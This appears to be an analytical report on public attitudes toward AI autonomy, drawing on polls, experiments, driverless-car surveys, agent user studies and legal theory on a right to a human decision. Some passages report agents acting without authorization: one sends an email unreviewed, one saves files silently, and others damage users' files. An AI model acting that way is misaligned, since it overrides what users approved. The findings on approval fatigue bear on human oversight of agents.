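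Concern about AI has not risen in step with its use. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in the series. That share then barely changed for three years, even though ChatGPT use more than doubled.

Although the total stayed flat, some age groups shifted sharply in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. This counts somewhat against the familiarity view, because younger adults use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share of older adults. Worry about jobs is one likely reason for the rise among younger adults. According to McClain and Park, 73% of adults under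 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

Overall confidence stayed flat in the Rutgers surveys, but the parties switched positions. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. The first wave took place around a presidential election, and a different party held the White House by the last, so people's confidence may depend partly on which party oversees the technology. Pew found a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, with Democrats now more sceptical than Republicans. Views on policy did not reverse, and 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

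Americans have also come to think better of AI's abilities, but not of its effects. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person. About as many people thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023, which suggests that poor performance is not the main objection to AI.

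Hope and anxiety have also risen together in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents annual surveys by the polling company Ipsos, which covered 30 countries in 2025. The share of respondents who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, but excitement there also grew by two points. The list of countries has changed over the years, so small movements in the global averages are weak evidence of a change in opinion.

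### Permission to act alone

None of these results directly measures whether people would let AI do more without asking. Pew's question about control comes closest, and the six-point increase in a single year suggests people were not becoming more relaxed. But the question covered AI in their lives generally, including an employer's screening software as well as an assistant they had chosen. Pew also found that 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Many of those who wanted more control may have wanted a way to opt out of AI rather than the power to approve an agent's actions.

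The Rutgers questions about letting AI make final decisions, on matters such as hiring and parole, would be a better measure, and the researchers had already asked them in 2025. Between 7% and 9% of New Jersey residents said then that they would allow this in each of the five areas. The 2026 result, fewer than one in ten, is for the whole country, and New Jersey residents were somewhat more likely than other Americans to have used AI. The two sets of figures therefore can't establish a trend, but they make a large increase in tolerance over that year look unlikely. The AIMS surveys also included repeated questions, but those were about AI minds and bans on advanced AI, not about permission to act.

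### Two decades of experiments

Experiments cover a longer period, and their results are more encouraging. Zehnle and colleagues combined 440 effect sizes from experiments published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants in total. They found that people on average responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). The table shows how this average changed over time.

| Published | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour | All responses |
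|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate | −0.47 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.12 |

Judgements of AI's competence improved steadily until they no longer showed aversion. Overall average aversion, however, was no lower in 2015–2019 than before 2010, and then fell by about two-thirds. People still felt and behaved somewhat less favourably towards AI even when they thought it was as competent as a human. In the Gallup results, too, opinions of AI's ability improved more than opinions of its effects.

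Aversion also depended on how researchers measured it. When the same participants judged both a human and an AI, the average was −0.38, twice the −0.19 in studies where each person judged only one. Many polls also have people compare the two directly, so they may record more aversion than people would feel when using an AI with no human alternative in view. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but were indifferent between AI and humans without expertise (+0.01). An agent that books flights usually replaces the traveller's own efforts, so the comparison with non-experts may be more relevant to consumer products.

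Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was slightly smaller when participants' choices had real consequences for them (−0.16, against −0.22) and when researchers recorded behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23), but chance could explain either difference. The few field studies found about as much aversion as the rest, so companies can't assume that reluctance will disappear once people use their products.

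In the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, which separated AI that advises from AI that acts, responses to AI also became more favourable, by 0.020 a year. At that pace, the average preference for humans in their data (−0.150) would disappear in seven or eight years. It would take about 17 years to offset the penalty for acting instead of advising:

0.335 / 0.020 ≈ 17

That sum assumes a linear trend, which may well not hold. The trend might also raise opinions of AI that advises and AI that acts by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar gap, with an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. A fall in overall aversion does not show whether people have become more accepting of autonomy in particular.

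The experiments and the polls conflict less than they seem to. Experimenters usually have people compare an AI with a human at one task, whereas Pew and Gallup ask about AI's place in society. Aversion to AI in an experiment can also shrink because people think less of the human it is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues' data end in 2023, so they predate the more negative mood that Gallup found in 2026.

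### Driverless cars

Pollsters have probably asked about driverless cars for longer than about any other autonomous machine the public can now use. Riding in one means letting AI act without approval, with much more at stake than when an AI buys a plane ticket.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has polled drivers about self-driving cars for a decade. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reports that three in four were afraid to ride in one. The share was 78% the next year (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017). It later fell to 63%, then rose to 71% within a year, an increase AAA linked to well-publicised accidents (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*). It was 66% in CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) and 61% in the 2025 survey that InsideEVs describes.

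Fear is lower than it was in 2016, but this has not meant more trust. In 2025, 26% of drivers were unsure. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the share who would trust a self-driving car as 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, or about three points for a figure as low as 13%. If the 2024 sample was similar, the margin on the change from 9% to 13% is about four points, so the apparent recovery is barely distinguishable from chance. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that drivers' interest in the technology's development also fell, from 18% in 2022 to 13% in 2025.

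AAA has long expected experience with self-driving cars to reduce people's fear of them. In Insurance Journal (2019), its spokesman Greg Brannon predicted that hands-on exposure in low-risk settings, along with better education, would play a key role in easing fears. In 2025, a spokesman for AAA in Idaho still said that fears might quickly subside once people had tried the cars. Between the two statements, robotaxis had begun carrying paying passengers in several cities.

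AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a separate annual random-sample survey of licensed drivers to compare attitudes toward different vehicles. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. They increasingly preferred technology that assists with steering and speed while the driver remains in charge. Their most common concern at every level of automation was a malfunction.

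The different trends for cars and trains more likely reflect what people knew about each vehicle than a change in who was included in the analysis. A train, for example, follows a track and doesn't have to avoid cyclists. The analysis covered only drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. As news of robotaxis spread, that group may have come to include people who were never especially interested in the technology, which could lower average comfort without anyone changing their mind. But a less interested group would presumably have been less comfortable with automated trains too, and comfort with those rose. Tolerance of autonomous machines can evidently rise for one use and fall for another over the same six years, so there may be no general trend that applies to AI agents.

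Opinion is mixed in Los Angeles County, where people can already hail a Waymo robotaxi. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% had used an autonomous ride service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a service with human drivers, such as Uber. Only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for rides with a human driver, and the difference was larger among women (21% and 13%).

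Americans' opinions of robotaxis may also differ from their willingness to use them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that people's impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) reports that the public may be warming to the cars but isn't ready to hand over the driving completely.

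### Whether use causes tolerance

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In a national survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, 72% of past riders said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala conclude in *America meets the self-driving car* that nothing matters more than first-hand experience. Similarly, YouGov found that daily AI users were more willing to let AI do tasks unsupervised than people who never use it, by up to 55 percentage points depending on the task.

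Such gaps don't prove that use makes people tolerant, because people chose for themselves whether to become users. Those who already trusted driverless cars were presumably more likely to ride in one, and the profile of the riders suggests that this self-selection is a serious problem. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The share was 12.8% among adults aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and over, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Younger, richer and more educated people also tended to be more comfortable with the cars, so some of the 51-point gap would probably exist even if riding changed nobody's mind.

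Riding may still have some effect, and AAA's nearly flat trust figures don't rule it out. Only about 7% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car. Even if riding accounted for the whole gap, it would have raised the national figure for comfort by less than four points:

0.07 × 51 ≈ 3.6

If experience does change minds, the effect will be hard to see in national polls until many more people have tried the cars.

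About three in four Americans wanted a way to take control manually if something went wrong, and past riders were as likely to want this as other people. The two groups were also equally likely to believe that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. If experience does build trust, it doesn't seem to weaken the wish for a veto, which fits the bounded-delegation view better than the idea that people will eventually stop caring about control.

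A second difficulty is that the group of users keeps changing. Suppose 50 people out of 100 use agents, and that 30 of the users and 15 of the non-users would let an agent pay without asking. Ten users who wouldn't allow it then stop using agents. The share who would let an agent pay rises from 60% to 75% among the 40 remaining users and falls from 30% to 25% among the 60 non-users. The gap grows from 30 points to 50, although nobody has changed their mind about payments. The opposite can happen when a product becomes popular, because reluctant newcomers lower the share among users.

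Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps with this. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years.

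| Use of AI in the past month | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46% | 54% |
| A few times or less | 47% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% |
| Everyone | 42% | 39% |

The gap between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points to 25, but the overall figure hardly moved. Meanwhile, the share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Pessimists giving up AI could have widened the gap, as in the invented example. The widening could also be due to chance, because each survey had only about 200 to 250 non-users, and the margin of error on the change in the gap is roughly 14 points.

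Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in those four months, so opinions could change in that time. But the published results don't report separately on people who started using AI and people who stopped, so they can't show whether use or opinion changed first. Even separate results would be hard to interpret for people who started using AI because something else, such as a new job, had changed their view of it.

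A stronger test would be a lottery in which a company gives free rides or agent subscriptions to randomly chosen applicants, then asks winners and losers the same questions several months later. The first experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were fairly close to this. They randomly assigned some participants to see a statistical model perform, and those participants were less willing to rely on it. The exposure lasted minutes and the model was far simpler than an AI agent, but the result shows that experience can reduce tolerance when it reveals mistakes. In their later work, participants who could adjust the predictions were more willing to use an algorithm again, so the effect of using an agent may depend on what it gets wrong and whether the user can correct it.

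## Whether poll answers hold up under other wordings and in practice

A rise of a few points in tolerance for AI autonomy means little if a different wording would have moved the answer by 15 points. Surveys about loans and shopping differ by at least that much, even when pollsters questioned similar people within a few months. Records of what people do with real agents provide a separate check, although someone who clicks "allow" may agree with the agent or may be tired of permission requests.

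### Two questions about loans

A quarter of Americans told YouGov that they would let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without human oversight, but in the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans. YouGov finished its interviews on 29 June 2026 and Rutgers began on 5 July, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the margin of error on YouGov's 25% is only about three points.

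| | YouGov | Rutgers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loan | The respondent's own | Loans in general |
| Other options | Degrees of willingness, from "definitely" to "definitely not" | AI assists a human, or nobody uses AI |
| Answers counted | "Definitely would" and "probably would" | AI makes the final decision |
| Sample | 1,126 adult citizens from an opt-in panel | 5,154 adult volunteers, recruited to match quotas |
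| Result | 25% | Under 10% |

Both samples were online volunteers, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. The answer options probably matter more. About half of Rutgers' respondents would keep AI out of each decision entirely, and roughly four in ten would accept it as an assistant or had no clear view. YouGov's question didn't offer the assistant option. If a little over a third of that four in ten had chosen "probably would" instead, that alone would produce the extra 15 points.

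A middle option can attract most of a sample, as it did in the Quinnipiac University Poll question about medical scans. If the poll had not let people choose both a human and an AI, most of them would have had to pick a side, and support for one or both sides would have looked much stronger.

People may also judge their own loan differently from loans in general. A borrower with a good credit record might expect a computer to approve her quickly and still think that banks shouldn't decide everyone's loan this way. Her two answers would be consistent, because one is about what she would accept and the other is about what lenders should do.

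Rutgers' finding that about half the public would bar AI from such decisions is in line with a survey that recruited its respondents at random. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) asked 4,073 US adults which kinds of personal data, such as employment history or location, they would be happy for an AI to use in financial decisions that affect them, and 40% chose none. The 25% in YouGov's survey is therefore better read as the share who might tolerate an automated decision than as the share who would choose one.

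### How a quarter of shoppers becomes two-thirds

The marketing agency Croud (2026) surveyed 2,000 US consumers and reported that 69% were open to AI buying things for them without their approval in at least one category. Support for any single category was much lower, ranging from 21% for new insurance to 27% for subscriptions, with an average of 24% across the ten categories.

The headline figure depends heavily on how many categories the survey lists and how much the answers overlap. If the same people had said yes every time, only 27% would have been open to at least one category. If each answer had been independent of the others, the share would have been:

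1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Careless answers add up in the same way. If everyone opposed such purchases but had a 5% chance of ticking each of the ten boxes by mistake, about 40% would appear open to at least one category (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Counting people who would accept AI purchases in at least one category also understates the effect of an approval step. In Croud's survey, 75% would let AI check out with their approval in at least one category, six points more than would let it buy without approval. Within individual categories, the average difference was about twelve points, and for groceries it was 19 (41% with approval and 22% without).

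Other surveys suggest much less enthusiasm. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans five questions it wrote with a director at the payments company Visa. Hale's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (2026) and Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* describe a survey by the consultancy Accenture.

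| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Croud | Open to AI buying without approval in at least one of ten categories | 69% |
| YouGov, with Visa | Very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases | 42% |
| Croud | Open to AI buying household essentials without approval | 26% |
| Gartner | Would let AI make the purchase decision, in the most popular categories | 11% |
| Accenture, in Blockport | Would let an agent start and complete a purchase without final approval | 9% |

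These results conflict less than they appear to. Among the 42% in the Visa survey, 81% would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorization, and 48% would not allow more than $25. So about 8% of all respondents would accept unapproved purchases above $100 (0.42 × 0.19), and about 22% would accept them above $25 (0.42 × 0.52). The 22% is close to Croud's average for a single category, and the 8% is close to Accenture's figure.

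The remaining difference between the Croud and Gartner results may come from what the AI decides. Gartner asked about the purchase decision, which includes picking the product, and a shopper might let an agent reorder her usual detergent but not choose a new brand. Croud's respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI. Croud matched its sample to the population only by age and gender, and 82% of the sample used AI, compared with 72% in the Rutgers survey.

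Croud sells services that help brands get recommended by AI, and its report advertises several of them. It has a reason to tell clients that shoppers will "delegate more than many brands realize", though it also advises them that purchases made with the shopper's approval are the larger market for now. Visa could earn money from payments that agents make. Gartner sells advice to marketers and recommends that they invest in tools for research and comparison. Its headline that "only 11%" would let AI decide leaves out that 11% was the highest share for any single category, so the share willing in at least one category could be higher.

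News coverage can omit a survey's qualifiers. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) opens with Croud's 69% and leaves out "at least one category". Headlines about the Accenture survey also used 74% for two different claims, trusting an agent more than a best friend (Hale) and trusting AI to shop (Blockport).

Strict wording can push the answer the other way. YouGov asked Britons to choose from a list what they would never trust AI to do in any circumstances, and the 72% who rejected AI acting without approval chose an item that specified approval "for each action". In the same survey, 42% would never trust AI to make travel decisions, so at least 30% ruled out unapproved action in general but not AI decisions about travel. Some of them might well let an agent choose a flight if it were not described as acting without approval for each action.

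### What respondents know about AI

Wording influences answers more when people are unsure what they are judging. On the Rutgers test of knowledge about AI, people judged statements accurate or inaccurate and scored 48% on average, about what they would have got by guessing. Meanwhile, the share who said they understood the basics of AI had risen from 50% to 59% in under two years.

People differ in what they think AI can do by itself. In the October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults by Eom and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 41.5% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, 33.3% disagreed and the rest took neither side. All respondents had already read an introduction explaining that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision".

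Someone who thinks AI can only follow orders might see little need to approve each step, or might assume that AI already asks for approval. The statement is also ambiguous. Most people at the time knew AI mainly through chatbots, which do wait for a prompt, so a respondent could have meant only that AI doesn't start anything unasked. That leaves open how it would carry out an instruction.

People were much more certain that AI makes mistakes. About three-quarters agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong, and 53% disagreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. Yet 65% thought generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, which fits poorly with the idea that it only follows orders. Answers about whether AI is reliable probably rest on firmer beliefs than answers about how much initiative it should have.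 Questions about initiative are the most likely to draw the random answers Converse described.

### Regret after delegating

Using an agent gives people specific actions to judge. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech each spent about half an hour giving five tasks to the agent OpenClaw, which had access to invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

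| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without showing it to them when asked what had been confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had not acted without her authorization. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought a "guardrail" should stop it from doing so before a person had reviewed it.

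The agent also saved a schedule to the students' folders without telling them, and eight of the 20 remarked on it. A saved file is easy to delete, so they were apparently bothered by not having known about it. After the session, 18 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again.

Pochampally, An and Chen conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Their comparison is imperfect because they classed the assignment check as irreversible and high-stakes, although the agent only identified a file and never submitted it. The email was the only task in which the agent did something the user couldn't undo, so the result may mainly show that people treat action differently from advice. The agent also did worst on the email, which could have lowered trust regardless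 of approval.

Even so, the students had just watched a capable agent work, and they still wanted the power that poll respondents ask for. No real professor received anything, so they had to imagine the consequences. They also had only one email to consider rather than forty, so a request for approval would have taken them a few seconds.

### Trust that grows faster than accuracy

Taking part in an agent's design can make people trust it more than its performance warrants. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy, such as when to charge an electric car. Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. In an hour-long interview, participants corrected the description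 and tried out the agent.

At the start, every participant preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some expected to allow it more independence once they trusted it. One participant who could not understand energy tariffs was happy to let AI find the best one for her. By the end, most felt that the agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could.

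Fell then gave the participants and their agents the same five scenarios separately, and their answers only partly matched. The agents were more decisive than the people and much more like one another, so they had lost some of the differences they were supposed to represent. Fell argues that participation can act as an "overtrust engine", because people who helped shape an agent feel they have checked it.

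With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how much trust the process added, or whether participants would have trusted a finished agent just as much. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because few people have settled views on when to run a dishwasher, and a participant might have given a different answer on another day. But if Fell is right, a user who gives her agent more freedom after months of adjusting it may be responding to her own effort as much as to the agent's record.

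### What programmers approve

The best records of actual behaviour come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use the agent, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints it. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users had all the agent's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

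Anthropic suggested that automatic approval may have grown because users gradually came to trust the agent, or because they had always wanted it to work more independently and changed the setting once they knew the product. Some of the growth could also come from dropout, if programmers who disliked the agent's mistakes gave up long before their 750th session.

Later figures suggest that many users hardly consider the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. A high approval rate could be sensible, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic tested whether people would notice a harmful one by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replacing a single permission request with a request to run a clearly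 dangerous command.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check that lets its agent work for longer.

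Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Independent research supports this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. Some had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change.

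Those reports show that requests can be both frequent and unreadable, and when they are, researchers can infer very little from a user's approval about what that user wants. The reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

### Preference or fatigue

An optimist about delegation could argue that behaviour reveals what people really prefer. Poll respondents can say they want to approve an AI's actions without having to handle the requests, whereas a programmer is interrupted by them every few minutes. If she switches the requests off, she has decided that the control is not worth the interruptions, whatever she might tell a pollster. This would support EY's advice to go by what people do with AI rather than by the fears they express.

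That account does not easily explain the testers' results. If they had judged that checking was not worthwhile, their attention would have had no obvious reason to fall during the session. Fatigue explains the decline directly, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes the same pattern for developers in general. Learning could also explain some of the decline, since 50 harmless requests in a row gave the testers reason to expect another.

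However, programmers do not approve everything automatically. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes, but a person who asks for changes has read the plan. These rejections and the higher rate of interruptions among experienced users suggest that many programmers want to set the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong, without confirming every command. If so, both readings are partly correct, because people willingly give up approval of routine steps, and fatigue leads them to give up some approvals they would have wanted to keep.

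The options available to users also limit what their behaviour can reveal about their preferences. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to repeated permission requests was an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. A user who chooses the reviewer may dislike both options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests another arrangement, in which people without a software background write plain-language rules about spending, sending and deleting.

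Default settings also make it hard to infer preferences from usage. Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the default. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A user who had no opinion and kept the default would therefore have seemed more willing to grant autonomy in September than in July. Usage figures from after the change would be informative mainly about the people who switched back.

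It is uncertain how far this applies to consumer agents. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, and they may face dozens of requests a day. A traveller buying one ticket sees a single request to spend her own money, so she has more reason to read it. In Croud's survey, 82% of AI users said they consulted at least two other sources after a recommendation, which suggests that shoppers check AI's suggestions when they are about to buy. But an agent that answers her email all day would put the traveller in much the same position as the programmers, and after dozens of requests she might approve a message she would never have sent herself.

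## What limits on deployed agents public preferences can justify

A woman who wants her AI agent to ask before it spends her money can choose that setting, and her preference is enough to justify it. A law requiring every agent to ask would need more justification, because it would also bind people who would rather not be interrupted. A limit on what agents may do is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, whether or not each of them likes it. Polls measure what people like, so they cannot by themselves establish that a limit is legitimate.

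### From a preference to a rule

A supporter of the final-say view might get from the polls to a rule like this:

1. Most people reject AI acting alone in certain domains, such as hiring.
2. Agents in those domains affect people who did not choose to use them.
3. Anyone who makes rules or decisions for other people owes them reasons they can accept.
4. The law should therefore require a human to approve what agents do in those domains.

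The polls support the claim about what people reject, at least for hiring, loans and parole. But many people want no AI in these decisions at all, and a rule requiring human approval would not satisfy them.

One practical argument for following such preferences, made by Lundgren and Tallberg, is that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches what they want, and to keep trusting it. In their seven-country survey, respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents did. Lawmakers and executives mostly belong to that group, so they can learn from polls about priorities they may not share.

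Whether an agent affects people who did not choose it depends on the task. An agent that screens job applicants affects people who had no say in its use, while one that orders detergent affects only its user. An agent that answers email falls in between, because the user chose it but the people who write to her did not. The argument therefore doesn't cover much of what people told pollsters they dislike.

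The argument depends mostly on the claim about reasons, which doesn't come from polls. Being outvoted doesn't give someone a reason to accept a rule. Suppose a fully automatic process would have hired an applicant a month sooner. She has little reason to accept the delay just because other people dislike machines. But she might well accept that every employer should have someone who can explain and correct a rejection, since she could need that herself. On this view, polls are useful mainly as evidence of what people have reason to want, though in a democracy public support also matters in its own right.

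Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a human's approval would supply acceptable reasons. A manager who approves 190 rejections in ten minutes, spending about three seconds on each, probably couldn't explain any of them.

### When aversion is a mistake

In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower success rate. Huq (2020) mentions the case in *A Right to a Human Decision* as one sign of public anxiety about machine decisions. It also shows that a government can leave people worse off by acting on that anxiety, since a family whose defective pipe is missed gains nothing from knowing that a person decided where to dig.

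If people are averse to AI because they are mistaken about its accuracy, a law that enforces their aversion requires everyone to act on that mistake. This objection is strong where accuracy is nearly all that matters, and defenders of human judgment have to show that something else matters too.

Another of Huq's examples, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, suggests what that might be. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it. The system may have been right about most applicants, but Taylor needed someone whose job was to check her result. People can want an explanation, an appeal and a person who answers for the result, and still believe that the machine is usually more accurate.

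Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines must make better decisions because people make such bad ones. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

When an AI is more accurate than a person, these replies support a right to appeal to a person better than they support a law requiring a person to make every decision. In an invented example, an AI wrongly rejects 40 of 1,000 qualified job applicants and a human recruiter wrongly rejects 80. Requiring the recruiter to make every decision would lead to 40 more wrongful rejections. If the AI decided but applicants could appeal to a person, and 20 of the 40 appealed and 16 succeeded, only 24 would still be wrongly rejected. Applicants would have both the more accurate system and someone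 to turn to. If the recruiter were more accurate, that alone would justify having a human decide, whatever the public preferred.

Consent also matters more when an agent's actions affect other people. A user can accept the risk that her agent will order the wrong detergent, but she can't consent for an applicant whom it might unfairly reject. By the same reasoning, other people's aversion to delegating is a poor reason to stop her from doing it when only she bears the consequences.

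### The right to a human decision

Several legal systems have turned the wish for a human decision-maker into a right, and Huq asks what could justify doing so. He focuses on government agencies that make many similar decisions and have enough past data to predict outcomes. This excludes most trials but includes decisions about welfare claims, bail and hiring.

He considers four possible grounds for the right:

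- human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving their own reasons;
- a machine may fail to treat each case individually or to give a reasoned judgment;
- machine decisions might harm society more widely, for example by concentrating power.

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He also argues that the line between human and machine decisions is blurrier than it looks, because people choose the data a system learns from and the outcome it predicts. On this view, the dispute is more about when humans get involved than whether they do.

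Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, well-calibrated predictions match observed rates, so about 80 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted 80% chance of repaying do repay. Huq's proposed right also includes due process, privacy and equality.

Huq would still keep machines out of some decisions, including those that call for a moral judgment and those where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision-maker wants to know. If no available measure tracks how well employees do their jobs, for example, he thinks an employer should stop using machines to evaluate them. This limit would apply even if every poll favoured automated evaluation.

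According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, the public now prefers human decisions but may eventually call for AI to make them. A rule justified by polls alone would then lose its justification, while one based on a claimant's need for reasons would keep it, although AI might by then be able to provide those reasons.

The philosopher John Tasioulas puts more weight on how a decision comes about. In Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the question is whether AI could properly replace judges. Tasioulas argues that the debate has concentrated too much on outputs, such as whether rulings conform to the law, and has neglected three features of the process:

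- explainability, or whether the people affected can understand the grounds for the decision;
- answerability, or whether someone can be called on to justify it and take responsibility;
- reciprocity, which is roughly the relationship between a judge and a citizen who live under the same law.

The published chapter opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One gives orders and hurries off to the next patient, while the other explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, the patient would have a reason to prefer the doctor who explains.

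Tasioulas treats process as one consideration among several, and so does not conclude that AI can never replace a judge. Tasioulas and Huq therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both deny that the value of participation and reasons rules out machine decisions everywhere, but Tasioulas thinks losing them is a real loss even when the machine gets the answer right. The poll respondents who would rely on a human to read a scan even if AI were more accurate may have had a similar loss in mind.

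*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) is a more recent and harsher assessment of the legal right. It considers the purposes the right might serve, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed at all of them. It proposes protecting human agency by other legal means, because keeping a person somewhere in the process is not enough to protect it.

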